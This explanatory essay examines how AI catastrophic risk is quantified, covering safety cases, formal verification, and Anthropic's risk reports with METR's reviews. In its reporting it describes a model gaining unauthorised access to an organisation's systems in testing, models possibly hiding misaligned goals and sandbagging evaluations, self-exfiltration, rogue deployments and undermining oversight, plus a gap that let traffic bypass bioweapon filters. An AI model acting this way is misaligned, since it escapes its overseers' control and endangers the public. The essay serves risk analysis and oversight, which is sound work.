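| It needs all three, and they may be related | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| It needs all three, and they are independent | Product of confidences | 61% |
| Each covers an equal share of the situations | Average | 85% |
| All three remove the same doubts | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently | Product of doubts | 99.7% |

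Suppose engineers want to show that a program contains no unreachable code (leftover instructions that should never run). Testing makes them 95% confident, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, makes them 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and confidence rises to 99.5%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the result by their confidence that the methods really are diverse. If that is 90%, overall confidence falls to about 89.5%, which is lower than testing alone provided. This seems too low, since the testing is still evidence even if the static analysis merely repeats it. By their own rule for claims that remove the same doubts, confidence can't be below 95%.

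The confidence required in the seven-component example would be much easier to reach if each component had two independent lines of support. Two lines held with about 91.5% confidence each would bring a component to 99.3%. But if there is a 1% chance that a single mistake undermines both lines, confidence in each component can't exceed 99%, and confidence in all seven together can't exceed about 93%.

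Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the example and found that multiplying was correct, because staff can revise the safety case only after detecting the attack, and can withdraw the system only after revising the case. Choosing a better rule therefore doesn't help with the example as it stands. The score is low because the plan has several steps that all have to work. To raise it, the developer would have to find further evidence for those steps or build a second way of stopping the system.

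### Counterexamples to confidence scores

Before Assurance 2.0 existed, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 other methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument (*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, 2016). They slightly changed the worked examples that proponents had published and checked whether the results still made sense. Nine of the methods gave implausible results, and the other three had no worked example that the researchers could use.

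One of Graydon and Holloway's examples concerns a system with 21 hazards. When the evidence about one hazard changed from strongly favourable to strongly unfavourable, the safety score for the whole system fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, and the method still accepted the argument. The 19 hazards with good evidence outweighed the bad result. Graydon and Holloway then relabelled those 19 hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence. The score fell to 0.079, and the method rejected the argument.

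In another example, confidence in a system's safety depended partly on whether its designers had identified every hazard. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list of hazards from 85% to 0.1%, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89% to 86%. A third method could give a very high rating to a hazard log written by one incompetent engineer and checked by another, because its questions were about whether the engineers were independent and had attended training.

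Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Assurance 2.0 would stop most of these cases before anyone calculated a score. A safety case is unsound if there is strong evidence that one hazard is uncontrolled, so the developer would first have to fix the system or the case. Their method also treats the list of hazards as a side-claim and multiplies confidence in the rest of the argument by confidence in the list. If confidence in the rest is 90%, a list that deserves 85% confidence gives 76.5% overall, and a list that deserves 0.1% gives 0.09%.

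This is a good answer to those two examples, but it relies mostly on the earlier judgement that the argument is sound, which people make without numbers. It also doesn't answer Graydon and Holloway's broader complaint that nobody has shown that confidence scores are accurate. The best evidence they found for any of the 12 methods was an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. They suggested checking whether different analysts get similar scores for the same argument, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby report no such test of their own method.

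Newer methods have the same gap. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) carries separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty up through an argument, similar to the three numbers Lohn uses for an expert's opinion. This is useful because it shows whether low confidence in the top claim comes from contrary evidence or missing evidence. But the paper's worked example doesn't show that the resulting figures are right.

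Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who write and review safety cases. Thirteen had negative views of quantitative methods and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend the figures mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak points. A developer can use a score of 20% to find the claim that lowers it most, even if the true figure might be 10% or 40%. But P(A) in Ord and colleagues' formula has to be about right in absolute terms, and these methods can't yet ensure that.

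### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The engineer Nancy Leveson of MIT objects to safety cases whether or not they contain numbers. She writes in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, "There is always a way to argue that something is safe". Someone whose goal is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will interpret unclear evidence as support. This confirmation bias can leave a developer highly confident in a bad argument.

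Her main example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review and wrote that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". The review also described a "culture of paper safety". The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the phrase to warn about staff who write elaborate arguments and do little to make the system safe.

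Leveson's alternative is to search for ways a system could cause harm. When analysts applied her method to a new American missile defence system, they found so many ways for a missile to launch by accident that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as its designers intended.

Peter Wilkinson, who had helped regulate Britain's offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, replied to Leveson (2011) in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, and says this is why Britain and Australia have regulators rigorously challenge each safety case. He also points out that detailed safety rules have a similar weakness, since following them doesn't prove that a system is safe. Leveson had written that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates.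 Wilkinson found no source for this claim and says North Sea data don't support it.

The evidence that safety cases work is also thin. Major accidents are rare and have many causes, so it is hard to show that a safety case prevented one. A 2003 review for the British regulator, which Wilkinson cites, found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, writing one was the first time they had thought about their operations so systematically. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections, such as the claim that companies write safety cases only after development ends, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

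### Searching for defeaters

Assurance 2.0 is meant to counter this bias by requiring a search for defeaters. A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a step in a safety case if it were true. It can contradict a claim, cast doubt on the evidence, or show that good evidence doesn't support the claim. In the seven-day example, someone might find that staff tend to ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure. The successful test would then be poor evidence about a real emergency. Until the developer refutes this doubt, fixes the problem or accepts the remaining risk, every claim above that step counts as unsupported, including the top-level claim.

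Barrett and colleagues recommend dividing the work as a court does. The developer's team makes the best argument it can for safety, and other people try to defeat it. The team first challenges its own work, for example by imagining that the safety case has failed and identifying the most likely reason. Colleagues who didn't help to write the case then attack it, followed by outsiders such as independent researchers, government agencies or evaluators like METR. Barrett and colleagues cite the missile defence review as a success for outside challengers, though the same episode also serves as an argument against safety cases.

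A review that finds no flaws in a safety argument has the same limits as a test that finds no problems in a model. If an argument has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw and a reviewer would find such a flaw half the time, finding none lowers the chance only to about 2.6%. Outside reviewers need enough time and access to reach that detection rate.

This process can't resolve some doubts. Developers can't test a model for attacks that nobody has thought of, so the seven-day plan relies on detecting them after release. If someone doubts that monitoring would detect them in time, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the remaining risk. The developer would then have to estimate the damage from an unknown kind of attack. Barrett and colleagues expect this problem to arise for many kinds of AI risk and suggest putting more emphasis on being able to withstand and recover from surprises.

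### Guaranteed safe AI

A mathematical proof seems to offer a way out, because its conclusion must be true if its assumptions are. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell helped to write, proposes building systems that come with a guarantee of this sort. The guarantee needs three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings
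- a safety specification, which states precisely what must not happen
- a verifier, which provides a proof or comparable assurance that the system meets the specification according to the world model

Suppose an AI system controls a boiler. The world model could be a set of equations for how the pressure responds to the valves, and the specification could be that the pressure stays below 10 bar. The verifier would check a proof that, under those equations, no sequence of the system's actions can make the pressure reach 10 bar. If the designers know a quantity such as the rate of heat loss only to within 10%, they can require a proof that holds for every value in that range.

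The guarantee can also be an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification. Tests, risk models and experts struggle to provide such a bound. Unlike a bound from random tests, a proof can cover every possible input, including those an attacker would choose.

The main criticism concerns the world model. In the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. To get equally strong guarantees about people's bodies or societies, researchers would need far better models and measurements than they have. The proposal's answer is that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the setting.

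This answer works for the boiler but much less well for a chatbot that answers questions about biology. A specification that no answer may help anyone cause an epidemic requires a model of disease and of everyone who might read the answers. A specification that the chatbot never prints a genetic sequence from a certain list is much easier to prove, but an attacker could ask for a sequence that isn't on the list, or for advice on laboratory work.

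### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some people think Rice's theorem makes it impossible to quantify whether AI safety measures are adequate. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print a forbidden word. Someone could take any program, turn off its printing, and add an instruction to print the forbidden word when it finishes. The checker's answer would then show whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always determine this, so the checker can't exist.

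Rice's theorem rules out a checker that is right about every program. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, or from designing a program so that its safety is easy to prove. A verifier can also reject every program it can't prove safe. It will then reject some safe programs, but it will never accept one that violates the specification.

The theorem also applies only to programs with no limit on their running time and memory. A language model with a maximum length for prompts and answers has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could check them all, but there are far too many to do so in practice. If a model recognises 100,000 different word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 100 fragments.

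Proofs can cover many inputs at once, but they become harder as models grow. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They still proved several properties of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, each with 300 artificial neurons, whereas large language models have millions. Designers can avoid analysing the whole network by letting it propose actions to a much simpler program, which carries out only those it can prove safe, but that program still needs a specification and a world model.

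### Where doubt goes when proofs are cheap

Cost has long been one of the main obstacles to proving software correct. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took roughly 20 person-years. In 2026 AI made large computer-checked proofs much cheaper, so developers may now be able to afford proofs about far more software and to redo them whenever the software changes. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a small, separate program checks every step.

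A computer-checked proof removes nearly all the doubt about the calculations in an argument, but not the doubt about its theory or model. If a developer is 99.9% confident in the theory, 99% confident in the model and 99% confident in the calculations, the chance of a flaw somewhere is about 2.1%, and perfect calculations would only reduce it to about 1.1%.

Experience with such proofs supports this. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems for coordinating groups of computers, all with computer-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly about the points where the proved code met other code, and none was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

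Specifications can also be wrong. Leveson says that accidents involving software usually come from flawed requirements, and that software can meet its specification and still be unsafe. If the boiler's specification limits only the reading on the pressure gauge, a controller can satisfy it by keeping the reading low, even when the gauge is broken and the real pressure is 15 bar. An AI system that searches for the easiest design to prove safe might well find one like this. People can leave the proof to a computer, but someone has to read the specification and understand what it leaves out. If AI also writes the specification, people have to check that it means what they intended.

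Proofs that take little effort to produce can help with this. Before building the boiler, its designers could ask an AI system to prove that the real pressure stays below 10 bar whenever the gauge reads less than 10. The attempt would fail, and they would see that they had assumed a working gauge. They could also require a proof under each of several world models, so that the guarantee holds if any one of them is adequate. This helps less if all the models leave out the same thing, as they might if one team or one AI system wrote them.

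A proof that a catastrophe can't happen makes P(X | A) zero, so the whole risk is P(X | not A) P(not A). If there is a 1% chance that the specification or the world model is inadequate, and a 1% chance of catastrophe when it is, the risk is 1 in 10,000. Boiler engineers can reduce the chance that their model is inadequate by comparing their equations with measurements from thousands of real boilers. Nobody has similar measurements of what people would do with a powerful AI model's answers.

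## Anthropic's risk reports and their outside reviews

Developers have to decide whether a model is safe enough without the measurements that boiler engineers have. Anthropic has published its reasoning for a series of such decisions, and METR has published reviews of that reasoning. The series began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led to catastrophe.

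METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examines whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm on purpose. Its main finding, as summarised in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), is that agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning one outside the company's control, but could not have made it hard to shut down. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies approved which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control. Because METR wrote the whole argument, its report is more independent than Anthropic's reports, but it shows less about how a company gets from its evidence to a decision.

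### Four ratings in February

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 covered four kinds of catastrophic risk and rated each one in words.

| Threat | Rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

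Anthropic was more precise about the severity of sabotage than about its likelihood. Sabotage here means an AI model tampering with the systems or decisions of an organisation that relies on it. The company said it was most concerned about sabotage that would greatly increase the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by 50% or more, but it described the likelihood of such sabotage only in words.

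Anthropic concluded from these ratings and the benefits of its work that its AI development so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test". This conclusion is hard to check without numbers. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If "very low" means 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected cost is $10 billion a year, and if it means 1 in a million, the expected cost is $10 million a year. Work worth $500 million a year to society would fail the test in the first case and pass it in the second.

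### METR's reviews of the February arguments

In March, METR reviewed a longer version of the sabotage argument, about Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) grades the main claims on quality of reasoning and clarity of evidence, and separately states whether METR agrees with them. METR found significant issues in the reasoning behind the overall conclusion but still agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

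METR agreed with three of the argument's four key claims. It was "uncertain" about the fourth, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests, partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because people had seen the model misbehave in ways that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught. METR also thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence for an upper bound on what the model could do by itself.

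METR's agreement relied partly on the weeks of public use without a major incident. Anthropic couldn't have used this evidence to decide whether to release the model, because it didn't exist until after the release. It also covered only known incidents. One of the four incidents in Anthropic's hacking tests happened in January, when an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found this incident only in August, in transcripts that an earlier search had missed. It happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but it shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for seven months.

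METR was more critical of the rating for automated research, the only one of the four with no qualification. The worry is that AI could do research by itself and speed up technology faster than society can cope with. Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests of this ability, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee could choose that answer whether they thought the chance was 1% or 49%.

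Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but noted that people may find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation than in a survey. Because Anthropic contacted only these five, it could correct answers that were too pessimistic, but it would have missed any of the other 11 who had misunderstood the question and answered too optimistically.

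METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of its own tests and because no one had credibly reported, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It also doubted that ruling out full automation was enough, because progress could still become dangerously fast if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research.

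### Dividing up the harm from misalignment

In August, Anthropic gave the argument about misalignment a more mathematical form. It defined the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that remains after mitigation. It then divided misalignment that arises naturally in training into three classes:

- known misalignment, which the company has reason to think exists
- unknown pervasive misalignment, which would affect the model's behaviour across a broad range of situations
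- unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in conditions narrow enough for training and testing to miss

The expected harm from each class is

P(it occurs) × harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated.

For example, if a class of misalignment had a 1 in 100 chance of occurring and would kill 10,000 people, and mitigation would prevent 90% of those deaths, it would contribute 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.1 = 10 expected deaths. Anthropic argued for a verbal description of each part of the formula instead of putting numbers into it.

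| Class | Does it occur? | Harm if it occurs | Would it be mitigated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very unlikely | Severe by definition | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Expected harm is low | (included in previous column) | Likely |

Two more claims cover what the three classes leave out. One is that the eight routes to catastrophe Anthropic considered, such as a model undermining safety research or copying itself to outside computers, are enough to judge the risk. The other is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

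Verbal estimates are difficult to multiply because readers can attach different numbers to the same words. For unknown pervasive misalignment, one reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 100 and "somewhat likely" to mean that mitigation would leave 40% of the harm. Another could just as reasonably take them to mean 1 in 10,000 and 10%. The first reader would expect 1/250 of the full harm and the second 1/100,000, a 400-fold difference.

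Anthropic concluded that pervasive misalignment was "very unlikely" by combining four weaker arguments. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each suggested that it was "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave and an examination of how the company had trained these particular models each suggested that it was "somewhat unlikely". For example, if the starting probability of pervasive misalignment is 50%, an argument for "unlikely" would by itself reduce it to 20%, and an argument for "somewhat unlikely" would reduce it to 35%. If all four arguments are independent, together they would reduce it to about 2%.

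### How much rests on one claim

The four arguments rely heavily on the first claim in Anthropic's case, that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", so they are not fully independent. Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit harm. Good behaviour by earlier models and good results in an alignment assessment are reassuring only if the models could not have hidden bad behaviour. The claims about mitigation also depend on the first claim, since a company can respond only to problems it notices.

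If the claim is false, both the probability of misalignment and the share of harm left unmitigated are therefore higher. Suppose that if models lack strong covert capabilities, there is a 1% chance of pervasive misalignment, and mitigation would leave 10% of the harm. The expected harm is then 1/1,000 of the full amount. If models do have these capabilities, suppose the figures are 10% and 80%, which gives 80/1,000. An evaluator who is 95% confident that models lack them should expect

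0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.08 ≈ 0.005,

or five times the figure that assumes the claim is true. About four-fifths of this comes from the 5% chance that it is false.

The first limitation Anthropic listed in its analysis was that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed. According to Mowshowitz, it conceded that many of its other claims would fail if its claim that these capabilities are limited did. The main evidence for that claim is that models do badly when researchers test them for such capabilities, but a model that had them might recognise the tests and do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, partly because tools that read a model's internal activity provide some reassurance, but he expects it to become less true over time.

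He objects more strongly to two other claims. He doubts the company would be even somewhat likely to mitigate the harm from pervasive misalignment that was still unknown, because the company would have failed to detect it. He also doubts that dealing with eight routes to catastrophe is much evidence about the others.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating for this threat stayed at some version of "very low" until August.

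| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2 | Low |

The April rating was still "very low" although the risk had increased, which shows that a verbal rating can stay the same when the risk changes. In August, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

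This explanation doesn't fit well with Anthropic's definition of risk as expected harm, which already includes uncertainty. Even a little doubt about a safety argument can multiply the expected harm, so incidents that made Anthropic uncertain enough to change the rating also meant that its arguments no longer supported the old one.

Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Mowshowitz noted that the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall rating could not have been "very low". He would lean towards "medium".

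The definition of the threat had also changed. In February it included harm a model caused inadvertently, such as through an innocent mistake in a high-stakes situation. The April report on Mythos Preview and the August report both excluded "honest mistakes". Leaving out one source of harm should lower the assessed risk, so the change from "very low" to "low" may understate how much the rest of the risk had grown.

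METR reviewed this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review was relatively lightweight and that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete.

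Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions. Because of the veto, readers still can't know whether Anthropic would have allowed a much harsher review to appear. For the May review of the automated-research section, Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if it had never appeared. METR expects its future reviews to have different terms.

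### Eleven months without a filter

The August report also revealed that one assumption behind the February ratings was false. In February, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among its main protections against known biological weapons. But some conversations bypassed them from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these protections, until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious thing in the report.

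The conversations came from outside contractors who gave feedback on the models' answers. According to Mowshowitz, their traffic was labeled as internal use, so the classifiers did not run on it. About 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges without the classifiers, or roughly 400,000 a day.

Testing the classifiers more thoroughly would not have revealed this. A red-teamer who spends 300 hours attacking a filter learns nothing about requests that never reach it. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 1,000 of the dangerous requests it checks, and 1 in 200 dangerous requests bypasses it. The overall miss rate is then 0.995 × 0.001 + 0.005, or about 6 in 1,000. Even a perfect filter would reduce the rate only to 5 in 1,000.

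The contractors were doing paid work and had no obvious reason to want a weapon, so the gap probably added little risk. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the larger concern is that there may be other mistakes like this. In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained unrestricted access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

The company also revised its February rating for these weapons from "very low" to "low". Anyone relying on the rating in February could not have allowed for this mistake, because nobody at Anthropic had noticed the gap. The assumption that the classifiers were running on all the traffic they should cover was easy to leave out of the argument, and probably much easier to check than whether a model can hide its goals.

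### Arguments for and against words

Mowshowitz complains that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. Similarly, METR noted in March that Anthropic had given no rough idea of how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave for that to count against the claim that it had no dangerous goals.

Other fields define their probability terms numerically. In American intelligence reports, "very unlikely" means a probability of 5% to 20%, and in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change it means 0% to 10%. When Anthropic calls severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", it presumably means a probability much lower than 10%, but readers have to guess the figure.

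The best defence of describing risk in words is that nobody has a number worth giving. On automated research, Anthropic wrote that the probabilities are "difficult to assess" and that it does "not have consensus on a specific likelihood". A single figure would hide that disagreement. METR also gave its verdicts in words, and its most useful criticisms were of evidence and reasoning. Because Anthropic had shared the staff survey's questions, METR could show that the survey was weak. A probability without those questions would have been less informative. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the risk reports at first but is now grateful for them, because Anthropic discloses embarrassing failures that it could have kept quiet.

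In August, Anthropic did estimate the risk from novel biological weapons numerically. As Mowshowitz recounts, the company put the chance that a given group would try to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. With ten such groups, the low figures multiply to 1 in 20,000 per decade and the high figures to 1 in 50, which is the 400-fold range.

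The numbers did not produce a tight bound, and Anthropic still summed up the biological risk as "low". But with the numbers, Mowshowitz could say exactly where he disagreed. He thinks 5% to 20% is far too low for the last step, especially given the history of accidents. He also expects that large states would be much more likely to try if they thought they could succeed.

### A threshold with a number in it

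Anthropic's threshold for automated research is numerical. It is met when AI doubles the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to speed up research. The company treats this as an early warning, not as a sign that the danger has already arrived.

In August, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it was less confident of this than before. Anthropic was more ambivalent in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

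METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

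With these figures, whether Anthropic had reached the threshold could depend even on the meaning of "attributable". If progress is twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. A strict reader could say that this falls short of the threshold, while someone who counted the whole speed-up because AI was its main cause could say that Anthropic had reached it.

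In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that it looked as if the company had already crossed it (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

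Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. In March, redacted material had made little difference to METR's conclusions, so readers could check most of the argument themselves. In November they had to rely much more on METR's judgement, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

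Anthropic's policy applies the threshold whether the company has observed the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The company could therefore accept that the threshold applied without deciding whether the speed-up so far was slightly below or above a factor of two.

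## Rules for deciding when risk cannot be calculated

Anthropic accepted that its research threshold applied to its models without first proving that they had crossed it. Developers, regulators and engineers use several other rules to decide what to do when they have no reliable figure for the risk. Two people who agree on all the evidence can still reach opposite decisions if they use different rules.

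### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any of its earlier models had. Its policy at the time required these for any model that reached a threshold much like CB-1, its present threshold for help with known weapons. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, although it had done so for every earlier model. This was enough to trigger the protections, even though Anthropic had not concluded that the model had reached the threshold.

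The reasoning is that an unnecessary safeguard usually costs much less than a missing one. Suppose stronger safeguards cost $50 million a year, and a dangerous model would cause an extra $10 billion a year of expected harm without them. They are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above $50 million divided by $10 billion, or 1 in 200. In general, if the safeguards cost C and prevent an expected loss of L when the model is dangerous, a developer should add them when

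p > C / L,

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous. A developer who can only say that p is between 2% and 60% doesn't need a better estimate.

Anthropic still used this rule in 2026, when it treated its models as having reached CB-1 without being sure they had. OpenAI had earlier done much the same with ChatGPT agent.

The rule is harder to follow when acting on it is expensive. If crossing a threshold meant keeping a model off the market at a cost of $5 billion, the same calculation would justify doing so only if the chance of danger were above 1 in 2. The company would also have a strong motive to decide that it could rule out the danger. At CB-2, the higher threshold, Anthropic relied on its best judgement instead of this rule.

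"Cannot rule out" also has no agreed meaning. One evaluator might rule out a danger that has a 5% chance of occurring, while another might require the chance to be as low as 0.1%. Once models pass nearly every test, evaluators cannot rule out any danger, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between models. The rule also covers only whether a model needs safeguards, so a developer must still decide whether those safeguards work.

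### Leaving a margin

Engineers design lifts to hold more than their stated load. An AI developer can leave a similar margin by acting while a model is still well below the level the developer considers dangerous. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The tests had to leave a buffer equal to a sixfold increase, so that if a model passed, its successor should still be below the danger level at the next tests.

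A margin has to allow for progress before the next test, errors in measurement, and users who get more out of a model than the testers did. Suppose new models arrive every ten weeks and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the rate METR found. Each model's time horizon is then about 1.6 times its predecessor's. If the measurement could also be too low by a factor of two, and users with better tools could extend the time horizon by half, the margin has to be a factor of 1.6 × 2 × 1.5, or 4.8. If the danger began at a time horizon of 100 hours, the developer would have to act at about 21 hours, and the best public models have already reached 27 hours.

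Allowing for every source of error in this way can set the trigger so low that every new model exceeds it. A bigger weakness is that nobody knows where the danger begins. Lift engineers find a cable's breaking load by pulling cables until they snap, but the 100 hours in this example is a guess, so a trigger set below it may leave no safety margin.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, requires safety margins. Ziosi and colleagues explain that these must allow for improvements in a model after its assessment, for tests that fail to draw out its full ability, and for safeguards that people circumvent or switch off. They found that companies' own policies often include no margin.

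### Reducing risk until it costs too much

British employers must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 court case about the death of a coal miner. The judges decided that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

Suppose a valve would save one life over a plant's lifetime, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. A simple cost-benefit comparison would reject the valve if it cost £3 million. A regulator who considers a cost grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit would require the valve at any price up to £6 million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has not fixed the multiple and expects people to argue for one in each case.

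ALARP needs an upper limit, because without one a company could justify an enormous risk by showing that reducing it would be very expensive. Koessler and colleagues give the example of Britain's nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, operators may run a risk if they have made it as low as reasonably practicable. The European Commission argued that British law was too lenient because European law gave employers an absolute duty to protect workers, but the European Court of Justice dismissed its case in 2007.

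ALARP is attractive for AI because a regulator can check, without knowing the total risk, whether a developer has taken the precautions that others take. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a SaferAI study, provides some evidence of what is practicable. It scored the written safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 51%, so most companies could promise much more than they do. But the criteria reflect SaferAI's view of good risk management, and the scores cover only what companies have written down.

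Deciding when a cost is disproportionate is much harder, because the answer depends on the size of the risk. Suppose a $20 million filter would halve the risk of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. If the annual risk is 1 in 10,000, the filter prevents $500 million of expected damage a year, and a developer should clearly buy it. If the annual risk is 1 in 100 million, the filter prevents only $50,000 a year, and its price is grossly disproportionate.

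### Fixing a numerical limit

American regulators derived the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours from accident records. They started with a rate of about one serious accident per million hours. About a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours, came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gave one per billion hours for each.
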